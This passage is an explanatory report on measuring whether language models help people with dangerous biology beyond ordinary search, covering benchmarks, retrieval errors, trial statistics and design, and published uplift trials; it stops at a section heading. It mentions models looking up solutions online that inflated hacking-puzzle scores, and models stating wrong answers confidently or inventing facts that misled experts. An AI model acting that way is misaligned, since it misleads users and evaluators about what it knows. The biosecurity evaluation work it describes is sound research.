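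The 2026 figures are not directly comparable with the human ones. Open answers are harder than multiple choice, which counts in the model's favour. But the EMBL team kept only questions whose source paper was free to read in Europe PMC, and LitQA2 has been public since 2024, so a browsing model might find the questions themselves. Test conditions can also affect scores substantially. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), LitQA2 was the only biology test on which models did not score below the experts, but their search tool already contained every paper the questions came from. Models with good search tools now seem to perform about as well as a motivated biologist with library access, and perhaps somewhat better.

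The most relevant figure in the table for the claim about o1 is GPT-5.4's 17.6% accuracy without search. It attempted all 91 questions and got 75 wrong, even though the source papers had been public for about two years by 2026 and it may well have seen some of them in training. If o1 told two experts something obscure from memory in 2024, this result is a good reason to ask whether it was right.

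Comparing average scores also can't show whether models find facts that experts miss. If people find 70 facts out of 100 and a model also finds 70, the model may have found the same 70, adding only speed, or it may have found all 30 that the people missed.

### Facts chosen to be hard to find

OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in 2025, tests persistence in searching on everyday subjects such as sport, history and entertainment. According to InfoQ (2025), human trainers wrote questions with a single short answer that would not change over time, then checked that leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, could not solve them. Those models therefore scored low partly because the trainers had chosen questions the models failed.

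The questions were also very hard for people. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that experienced trainers attempted 1,255 questions and, within two hours, found what they thought was the answer to 29.2% of them. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the official one, so the trainers got about 25% of all the questions right.

Newer models do much better, at least under controlled conditions. *BrowseComp-Plus*, a later version from 2025, replaces the open web with a fixed collection of documents that includes the ones needed for each answer. On this version, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a basic keyword search and 70.1% with a better search engine. The model was the same in both cases, so a claim about what a model can or can't find is incomplete unless it specifies the search tool. The human score of 25% isn't comparable with these results because people searched the open web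 under a time limit.

### The virology test

Tests about pathogens are harder for outsiders to check than tests about football results, because the questions stay private. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment went wrong. The answers are hard to look up because the particular failure may never have appeared in print.

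OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives results for 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, without naming the test. Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's o3 model trained to browse, scored 62% without its extra safety training and 55% in the public version. Because the questions and answers had never been online, OpenAI concluded that browsing helped the model find useful background, not solutions to copy.

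Copying answers found online can inflate a model's score considerably. On a set of professional-level hacking puzzles in the same system card, the model's success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% once OpenAI removed the attempts in which it had found hints or solutions online. The virology questions have no published answers to copy, so that result is fairly good evidence that published material helps a model answer questions even when the answers themselves aren't published.

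The test is weaker evidence about human searchers. Every model that OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat what the card calls the average human baseline. But the card omits who those people were, how closely the questions matched their specialities and whether they could search the internet. A virologist with journal access and time to search might have done much better than the average.

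Government testers have found the same general pattern with later models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares them with PhD-level specialists on more than 280 private, open-ended biology questions. The specialists scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts. These results measure the quality of answers, though, and an expert who answers a question poorly may still be able to find a good answer.

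### How retrieval goes wrong

Invented references are the best-known failure. A model without search writes text that resembles a citation, but the paper may not exist. Browsing makes this less common because the model can link to pages it has opened. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 13% for Deep Research and 20% for o1 on a test of facts about people. The 13% figure overstates Deep Research's error rate, because in some cases the model was right and the answer key was out of date.

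When models can browse the web, a subtler error becomes more important, in which the model cites a real source that doesn't support its claim. Skarlinski and colleagues had experts grade statements from AI-written articles about human genes and from the matching Wikipedia articles, without telling them which was which. In the AI-written articles, 13.5% of statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia. The model did better than Wikipedia's volunteers, but relying on any single statement from it would still carry a real risk.

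Models also tend to answer when they should decline. In the LitQA2 rerun, GPT-5.4 with web search answered 84 of the 91 questions and got 20 of them wrong, even though its instructions let it abstain. The biologists in 2024 were wrong about as often when they answered, but people who are unsure often sound unsure, whereas a model can state a guess in the same tone as a well-sourced fact. When Skarlinski and colleagues had a system look for contradictions between papers, human experts agreed with one another on about 76% of claims and with the system on about 60%. The researchers suspected that overconfidence was the main reason for the lower agreement.

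Retractions cause a related problem because copies of a retracted paper usually remain on other websites without the journal's notice. A model trained on the paper before its retraction has learned the claim without the warning, and a browsing model may open a copy that lacks the notice. Papers that were never retracted can also mislead. From a sample of 93 biology papers, Skarlinski and colleagues estimated that the average paper contains at least 1.6 claims that other published work contradicts, so a searcher who stops at the first clear statement may have found one that is wrong.

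An expert will catch some of these mistakes. Ouagrham-Gormley worries that users who need a model's help can't tell when it is wrong, and this applies especially to obscure facts. The fewer documents contain a fact, the harder it is to find and to check, because there are fewer other sources to compare. The LitQA2 benchmark was designed to use facts that appear only once in the literature, and even a specialist may have to choose between trusting the paper and repeating the experiment.

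Asking another model to do the checking helps only partly. In tests with the EMBL tool, the best system judged 419 biological claims against the literature and agreed with the experts on 80% of them. Laurent and colleagues treat spotting unsuitable studies as a separate skill, and included 150 questions that ask a model to explain why a panel of medical experts rejected a particular study as evidence.

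### What it would mean if six experts failed

The body of the 2025 safety report stated that expert evaluators could not find certain details online. The evidence does not establish that all six of OpenAI's experts searched for the same detail and failed, but if they had, it would be possible to calculate how much that showed.

Let *p* be the share of comparable experts who would find the detail if they tried. If the six are a random sample and search independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)⁶. Statisticians commonly rule out values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains solves (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.39. So even if all six fail, as many as 39% of similar experts might succeed.

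The 39% figure is an upper limit, and the true share of people who can find the detail could be zero. Six people are too few to distinguish between those two possibilities. If the true share were 39%, at least one of five people searching separately would find the detail more than 90% of the time. To lower the limit to 5%, 59 people would have to search and all of them fail.

Only two of the six reported such a gap. If those two had searched properly for the same thing and failed, the limit would be 78% by the same formula.

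The calculation also assumes that someone chose the detail before the search began. Suppose a model mentions a hundred facts, each of which 30% of experts could find. The chance that six experts all miss a given fact is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. About a dozen of the hundred would look impossible to find, and people would remember and report those. Experts who share training and databases also tend to miss the same things, so six of them may provide less evidence than six independent searchers.

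Whether a fact counts as hard to find also depends on how long people search. The BrowseComp trainers gave up after two hours, while the LitQA2 biologists had a week, so a fact the trainers missed might turn up in a longer search. Skill varies too, even among people with similar qualifications. The nine biologists averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, although part of that spread comes from the differences in the questions they were given.

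Subscriptions also affect what experts can find. The biologists could read whatever their universities subscribed to, but an expert without a subscription may miss paywalled material that a developer had licensed for training. An attacker could get past the paywall with a university login.

All of this also assumes that someone has checked that the detail is true, because searchers can't find a detail that the model made up.

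### How much is in plain view

Some dual-use information can be found without skilled searching. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website for biology preprints, which are papers not yet reviewed by a journal. A keyword filter kept 2,361. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on each of 17 signs of dual-use concern. They ran the scoring three times and flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on any sign.

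The 23% figure applies only to papers that the filter had already picked out as relevant. If the unscored papers resembled the scored ones, the total would be about 550 papers, or roughly 1% of everything screened.

Even that number depends heavily on which model does the scoring. A second model gave the filtered preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, and no large panel of human experts has checked which model was more accurate. GPT-4.1 did at least seem able to tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, since its scores were close to zero for a comparison set of 500 bioRxiv preprints that the filter had rejected.

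Sharma and colleagues state that they mapped what is openly available and did not measure whether anyone could use it. They screened titles and abstracts, which ordinary search engines handle best, so their result gives some support to the view that much of this material is already public. A model adds little by finding an abstract that a keyword search would also find. They did not screen methods sections or supplements, where the practical detail usually is and where searching is hardest.

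## How to measure what a model adds to ordinary search

A randomised controlled trial is the fairest way to find out what a model adds. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from people who don't. If amateur clock repairers could pick their own tools, the keenest might pick the chatbot and do better because they tried harder, making the chatbot seem more useful than it was.

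Researchers call such trials human uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer, since not every trial finds that people do better with AI. They interviewed 16 people who had run or were running these trials. The interviews covered 16 trials, six of them in biology, and the interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16 because of security or commercial secrecy. The word "uplift" also varies in meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human participants.

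### Choices that tilt the result

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which traits of an attacker matter and find volunteers who share them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that some organisations test their own employees or people with security clearance, who may know far more than many attackers would. Such a trial will probably understate how much the model helps a beginner, though a trial with complete beginners may understate how much it helps someone with moderate skill.

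Participants' motivation can also distort the result. Real attackers may persist for months, while a bored volunteer may give up on a search engine long before giving up on a chatbot, which would make the chatbot look more useful than it is. McCaslin and colleagues suggest fair hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses also give people in the comparison group a reason to cheat, most obviously by using a chatbot at home. This would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the model's effect.

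Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took more care than most researchers to make the comparison fair. Their 153 novices worked for eight weeks on laptops the researchers supplied. The researchers blocked language models for the comparison group on both the laptops and the network, and blocked email and messaging for everyone. In a final survey, four of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The main analysis also counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding such people can make a group look better than it was if its struggling members leave more often than the other group's.

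A short trial can overstate or understate how much a model helps. If repairers need an hour to identify the right spare part with a chatbot and a day with a search engine, a two-hour test would show a large benefit and a week-long test would show none. The short test would therefore exaggerate the benefit to an attacker with plenty of time. But a short test will understate the benefit if people need weeks to learn how to get good help from a model, or if nobody can finish the task in the time allowed.

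Untrained participants make a model look less useful than it would be to practised users. Several people who had run trials told McCaslin and colleagues that participants tend to underuse AI. Some don't know, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. But training only the group that gets the model can make it look more useful than it is, because the training may also teach some biology. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups.

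If the model refuses some requests, the trial measures the product with its safeguards, and the result understates what the model could do for someone who got around them. A helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse requests, gives a better measure of capability but overstates what an ordinary customer would get. Either is reasonable to measure, as long as the report states which one was measured. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and let participants switch between three companies' models so they could check one model's answers against another's. That design suits a question about AI in general, but is less useful to a company deciding whether to release a particular model.

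Graders may also unintentionally score the AI group's answers higher if they know which answers those are and expect them to be better. Hiding the groups, which researchers call blinding, removes most of this bias. But models write fluently and at length, and a grader may still reward the fluency when the content is no better, which exaggerates the benefit. OpenAI adjusted the formatting in the o1 comparisons to try to address this. Separately, random differences in graders' scores make a real effect harder to detect.

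Participants can't be blinded in the same way, because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Someone who hoped for the chatbot and got only the search engine may not try as hard. Paskov and colleagues list such expectations among the problems that the standard remedies don't fix. The only problem they class as specific to language models is that the model may change during the trial. If a developer updates the model or its filters halfway through, participants who start late are testing a different product. Freezing one version solves this, but the developer has to agree to keep it available.

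### What counts as ordinary search

Web searches now come with AI-written overviews, which can shrink the measured benefit of a model, so researchers have to define what "internet only" means. McCaslin and colleagues mention the workaround of allowing only the kinds of online resources available in 2023, a rule that Anthropic has used. The rule is hard to enforce because, although researchers can block chatbots and certain search engines, they can't remove AI-written text from every website.

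Strictly blocking AI tools in the comparison group could exaggerate the model's benefit. The group then works with tools that hardly anyone uses any more, and volunteers who are used to asking chatbots may be worse at searching than people were a few years ago.

Researchers also have to choose between comparing a new model with no AI at all and comparing it with the models that people can already use. The company frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to release differ on this. In the survey by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. Amazon, where several of the survey's writers work, gave its own comparison group a traditional search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

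The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 20% of amateurs can repair a certain clock with a search engine alone, and that each of five successive chatbots raises the figure by four percentage points. Every company can truthfully say that its latest release added little to the previous chatbot, yet the fifth chatbot has doubled the success rate of search alone, to 40%. A company deciding whether to release one more model has some reason to compare it with earlier models, because those would remain available even if it withheld the new one. That comparison assumes that attackers can use the earlier models, which depends on whether those models refuse to help. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger needs the comparison with search alone.

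### Harmless tasks as stand-ins

Researchers can't run tests with real weapons, so they use a *benign proxy task*, a harmless task that needs similar skills. For example, a criminologist could test whether a manual helps burglars by asking people to open practice locks at a bench. If the manual helps them, it may also help burglars open real doors. But a real burglar would also have to avoid alarms and neighbours, and get the lock picks that the criminologist supplied in the test.

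Such gaps can bias a result in either direction, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. A proxy may overstate how much a model helps if the task is too simple, or if the researchers provide facilities that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It may understate the help if volunteers have less time and determination than a real attacker.

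Harmless and harmful tasks differ in other ways that a trial can't easily measure. A harmless task is likely to have more tutorials online, so the group with only a search engine may do better than it would on a harmful one. A model with its safeguards on will also refuse fewer questions about harmless work, which makes it look more helpful to an attacker than it would be.

Written plans are a cheaper proxy. Volunteers write down what they would do, and experts predict whether it would work. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found such tasks "highly dubious" as a substitute for real work. Practical trials partly answer this objection, but they cost more and take longer, so they usually have fewer participants or cover less of the work. Researchers also have to choose between giving participants a whole project with few instructions and testing one skill closely.

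### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 20% of amateurs can repair a clock with a search engine, and that a chatbot really does raise this to 40%. Chance alone could hide the difference in a small trial, or create one where none exists. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the "5% level"), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about ("80% power"). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

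*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 82 people per group. The denominator has the most effect on group size, because halving the difference between the two rates cuts the denominator to a quarter.

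*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The last column of the table uses this stricter level.

| Real rise in success | People per group at the 5% level | People per group at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 82 | 139 |
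| 5% to 10% | 435 | 738 |
| 20% to 24% | 1,683 | 2,855 |

The first two rows both show a doubling, but detecting the second takes more than five times as many people. This makes it hard to study rare and difficult tasks, where few people succeed with or without help. The third row shows the step from one chatbot to the next in the example above. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor would need well over 3,000 volunteers to detect a gain of that size.

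Real trials are much smaller, with a median of 110 participants in Paskov and colleagues' interviews. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 40% only about 63% of the time, and a rise from 5% to 10% about 17% of the time. Trials that grade work on a scale can use fewer people than these figures suggest, because a score contains more information than a pass or a fail.

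### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Suppose ten amateurs try to repair their clocks with a search engine and ten others with a search engine and a chatbot, and that two of the first group and four of the second succeed. The success rate has doubled, but the difference is far from statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time even if the chatbot were useless. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about 20 percentage points worse with the chatbot to about 50 points better. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm, so the headline "chatbot makes no difference" would be wrong.

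Larger trials can have the same problem when success is rare. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the main sequence of tasks, but so few completed it in either group that the interval ran from about a quarter of the comparison group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) warned against treating two small trials with models from 2023 as definitive or as a guide to later models. Neither trial had found a statistically significant advantage over search engines.

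A trial can provide evidence that a model adds little if the researchers decide beforehand what size of benefit would matter and recruit enough people for the confidence interval to exclude a benefit that large. If a ten-point rise would matter and the interval runs from minus three to plus four, the result is reassuring.

Small trials can also overstate effects. When groups are small, only a large difference is statistically significant, so the trials that report an effect tend to be those where chance made it look bigger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that when other teams repeat experiments in the social and behavioural sciences, they typically find effects less than half the original size.

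*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot and proposes that researchers watch how people use AI, and learn how it helps or misleads them, before running tests that give a single yes-or-no answer. That is sensible for a pilot, which may reveal that people ask the wrong questions or ignore good answers. But a company deciding whether to release a model still needs an estimate of how much it helps.

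### Amazon's Threshold Exceedance framework

Each study in this field defines novices, tasks and success in its own way, which is one cause of confusion. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published their framework in July 2026 to get researchers to settle these definitions before collecting any data.

*Eligibility* sets a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not have finished a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues think that people below the minimum couldn't act on the model's advice. They exclude people above the maximum partly because including experts would inflate the measured effect. This seems backwards for a randomised trial, because experts would be in both groups and probably make the effect look smaller. Their better reason is that most company frameworks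 focus on non-experts. Excluding experts does mean that their framework can't address Palacios's worry about experienced actors.

*Scope* specifies in advance which kinds of weapon a trial covers, which parts of the work participants must plan and how serious the intended harm must be. *Materiality* is the rule for deciding whether a benefit is large enough to count. The difference in scores must be significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple tests, because a trial that checks twenty scores would otherwise produce one false alarm on average by chance. The difference must also be at least 10% of the scale's range, or ten points on a scale from 0 to 100.

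The second condition keeps a trivial difference from counting as material just because the trial was huge. But it measures the gain in percentage points, so a rise in the estimated chance of success from 5% to 10% would never count, however many people took part. That might be fine for an ordinary product, but a government could want to know if the chance of a rare and catastrophic event had doubled.

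The most useful part of the design separates help in writing a plan from help in revising one, since a model could be good at one and poor at the other. One group plans with only a search engine, and another has the model from the start. A third group plans without the model on the first day, then uses it to improve its plans on a second day. Comparing first-day plans made with and without the model shows how much it helps people who start from nothing, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing the third group's two versions shows how much the model improves existing work, or revisionist uplift.

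No group revises its plans without the model. The third group has six hours on the first day and four more on the second, and most people would improve a plan if they slept on it and had more time. Some of the improvement in the revision score therefore comes from the extra time, not the model. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the two effects.

The framework requires a material gain in both writing and revising, so an inflated revision score can't meet the standard by itself. The same rule makes real effects easier to miss, because a model that greatly helped people start a plan but did little for those who already had one would not meet the standard.

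Amazon applied the framework to an unreleased model with 527 participants across the four weapon types. The participants knew the model only by an invented name, and the graders did not know which plans had involved it. Before grading, staff removed telltale phrases such as "the LLM told me". Four to six experts scored each plan, and another expert joined when scores differed widely. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but they describe trying to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models and don't explain what part chance played in the assignment.

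Some of the framework's additional criteria have no comparison group. One counts a conversation as scientific instruction if a single reply contains a word such as "steps" and a word such as "gram", so a bread recipe would pass. Such a test shows that people asked for instructions and got them, but it gives very little evidence about whether they could have found the same instructions elsewhere.

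### Why multiple-choice scores say little about risk

Human trials are slow and expensive, so companies rely heavily on question-and-answer tests that a computer can mark. When Ho and Berg examined eight AI developers in June 2025, such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the published tests were already *saturated*, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

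Ho and Berg argue that these tests are more informative when models fail. A model that can't answer basic biology questions is unlikely to help an attacker much, but a high score doesn't show that a model would help, because a person with the right answers may still be unable to use them. Some of the tests are also artificial. In one, the model has to spot errors planted in published laboratory instructions, but a real user could look up the correct version.

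Ho and Berg make a partial exception for the Virology Capabilities Test, which was not yet saturated. Its creators reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own areas. If this is the human baseline that OpenAI left unexplained in its Deep Research card, the models beat specialists who could search, a more impressive result than it seemed. Even so, Ho and Berg hesitate to infer from any test of this kind that amateurs would benefit.

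Ho and Berg also criticise the way companies report their human trials. In one trial with Claude Opus 4, the internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for serious concern at five times that score, or 125%. No model could have reached this threshold if the maximum score was 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of the scale. Overall, Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its protections because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

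### What a report should disclose

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 things a company should disclose about its question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capability. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The list includes the exact version of the model, its safeguards during testing, how graders worked and how often they agreed, and how uncertain the scores are. If people took the same test for comparison, the company should describe their qualifications, how long they had and what tools they could use. Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information to check the work only if it earns a full point on every item.

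Under the standard, a company should also report what result would have changed its mind, and whether it wrote this down before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the company could see a score and then decide that it is acceptable. Where details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

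STREAM grades how a company reports a test, not the test itself, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if it was described honestly. Its formal criteria also don't cover human trials. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on those, such as reporting how researchers chose the task, recruited participants, trained them to use AI and watched for cheating.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which covers human trials, has 33 guidelines and a template sentence. Researchers fill in who took part, what access to AI they had, how much their results changed, how uncertain that figure is, what the comparison was and how long the study lasted. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better, but the template is still a quick way to check a claim. If the blanks can't be filled in, the claim probably goes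 further than its evidence.

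## What comparisons with internet search found

Since the start of 2024, researchers and AI companies have published at least ten trials in which people used a language model to help them write answers or plans about dangerous biology. Nearly all had a comparison group that worked without a model. The trials that used models from 2023 found no significant benefit, while several that used later models found large ones. The trials tested only written work, so even a large benefit doesn't show that the participants could have done the work in a laboratory.

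### Little sign of a benefit at first

RAND ran the earliest of these trials. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on 15 teams of researchers who played attackers planning a biological attack, each team in one of four fictional scenarios. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eleven also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023.

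Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws), once for its biology and once for its practicality. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for practicality would get a 3, where an ordinary average would give it a 5. This makes sense because a plan has to be workable on both counts to succeed.

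Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better. Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the *p*-value as 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about two times in three.

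The trial compared only four internet-only teams with eleven teams that had a model, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the difference had to be about 1.8 times the usual spread between teams (the standard deviation), which is roughly the gap in average height between men and women. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the members' skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. Three of the teams with a model also lacked experience in biology, while none of the internet-only teams did, which may have lowered the model group's scores.

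Even so, RAND's headline finding was that the models of the time could not help plan a biological attack, which is a firmer claim than the result supports. RAND also noted that the models' alarming outputs generally mirrored what was already on the internet. That is relevant to whether models reveal secrets, but a model could still help an attacker by collecting such material faster.

OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month, January 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and the graders didn't know who had used the model.

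GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. More people also scored at least 8 for accuracy, OpenAI's threshold for concern, on almost every task. None of these gains was statistically significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

That correction was severe. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people gave up to 50 comparisons, and correcting for all 50 lowers the usual 5% significance threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone, though it didn't specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both. Researchers can't fairly drop the correction after seeing the results. But OpenAI also argued that missing a real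 danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm. If so, it would have done better to choose one main measure in advance and test only that.

Some of the gain in completeness scores may reflect longer answers rather than better knowledge. OpenAI noticed that language models write at length, while people who search the web don't always write down every relevant detail they find.

Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024 with 30 experts in three groups, and according to Gupta and colleagues it found no significant benefit either.

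In 2025 Kevin Esvelt, the MIT engineer who showed his chatbot transcripts to the New York Times, published a trial called *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. He asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a hypothetical biological threat that was new to them. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, though the difference was not significant. Many of the problems he found came from models inventing things that the biologists then believed, so the worry that users can't spot a model's errors isn't confined to novices. Experts outside their own specialty may be almost as easy to mislead. Esvelt is among the people most worried about AI and biology, so he is unlikely to have designed the trial to make models look useless.

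### Larger gains from 2025

The results changed with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Gupta and colleagues report that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the Opus 4 group's average must have been about 63%.

Each group had only eight to ten people, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test. In a group of nine, one participant scoring 90% instead of 40% raises the average by more than five points. The 38-point gap is too large for one outlier to explain, but the ratio of 2.53 is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest. A high score also doesn't mean a plan would have worked. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that even the best plan in a similar trial contained mistakes that would have made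 it fail.

Anthropic later tested people who already knew the subject. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists who had the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In 2026, it reported a trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. This time the difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

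The experts in Anthropic's two trials benefited a good deal from AI, which supports the virologist Gustavo Palacios's concern about experienced people using it. However, Anthropic designed, ran and reported the trials itself, and nobody else has repeated them.

The most detailed study of novices comes from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data for them, and SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (*In silico* means on a computer.) The participants worked through eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. When they had AI models, they could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro,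 and check one against another. Otherwise, they used web search with Google's AI overviews turned off.

Zhang and colleagues state that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This widely repeated figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Novices without a model got about 5% of answers right, or one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives one right answer for about every 4.6 wrong ones, or 18%, which matches the "over 17%" that the paper reports. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without. By the same arithmetic, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, so even the low end is more than double the accuracy of novices without a model.

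Most of the evidence comes from ten of the 57 participants. These ten had no scientific background, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, and answered the questions in six of the eight sets. Going by the study's counts, they produced roughly 390 of about 450 answers. The other 47 could program and typically did one long computer task each. The ten alternated between working with and without models, which is a good design because it compares each person with themselves. But ten people, most of them staff paid by the hour, are a narrow basis for a claim about novices in general.

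Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on a test of general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

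The comparison was uneven, though, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. The short time limit also makes the experts' low score on the virology test, which Ho and Berg give as 22.1%, less surprising. The experts could search the internet, but half an hour is very little time to find an obscure detail. These scores don't show that a novice with a model knows more than a virologist, or that a virologist with a free afternoon couldn't have found the answers.

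### Models that did better without people

In 2024 OpenAI said it used human participants partly because a person can correct a model's mistakes and ask follow-up questions, and so will often get better information from it than an automatic test would. By 2025 this was often no longer true of novices. Zhang and colleagues gave the same questions to the models alone, and the best model beat people using models on most of the question sets. On molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with access to them. On a broader set of research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

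A novice who had copied the best model's answers without reading them would therefore have done much better than most novices who used their own judgment. Someone who can't judge an answer will sometimes replace a right one with a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The novices also had several models that could disagree, and no way of knowing which was best. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers.

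The clearest exception was a difficult general exam called Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a person adds something on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because some participants had found its questions posted in full online. The exam therefore provides the weakest evidence on whether people improve on models.

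Models also made people more confident, often without good reason. Novices who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them. A person planning something dangerous would have to commit money and months of work to such answers, and more than half of the ones they felt sure of would be wrong.

These results suggest that the other trials here may considerably understate how much the models could have helped, because each trial measures only what a particular group of people got from a model. The measured benefit may rise as people get more used to working with models, even if the models stay the same.

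### Two trials in 2026 that found little or nothing in biology

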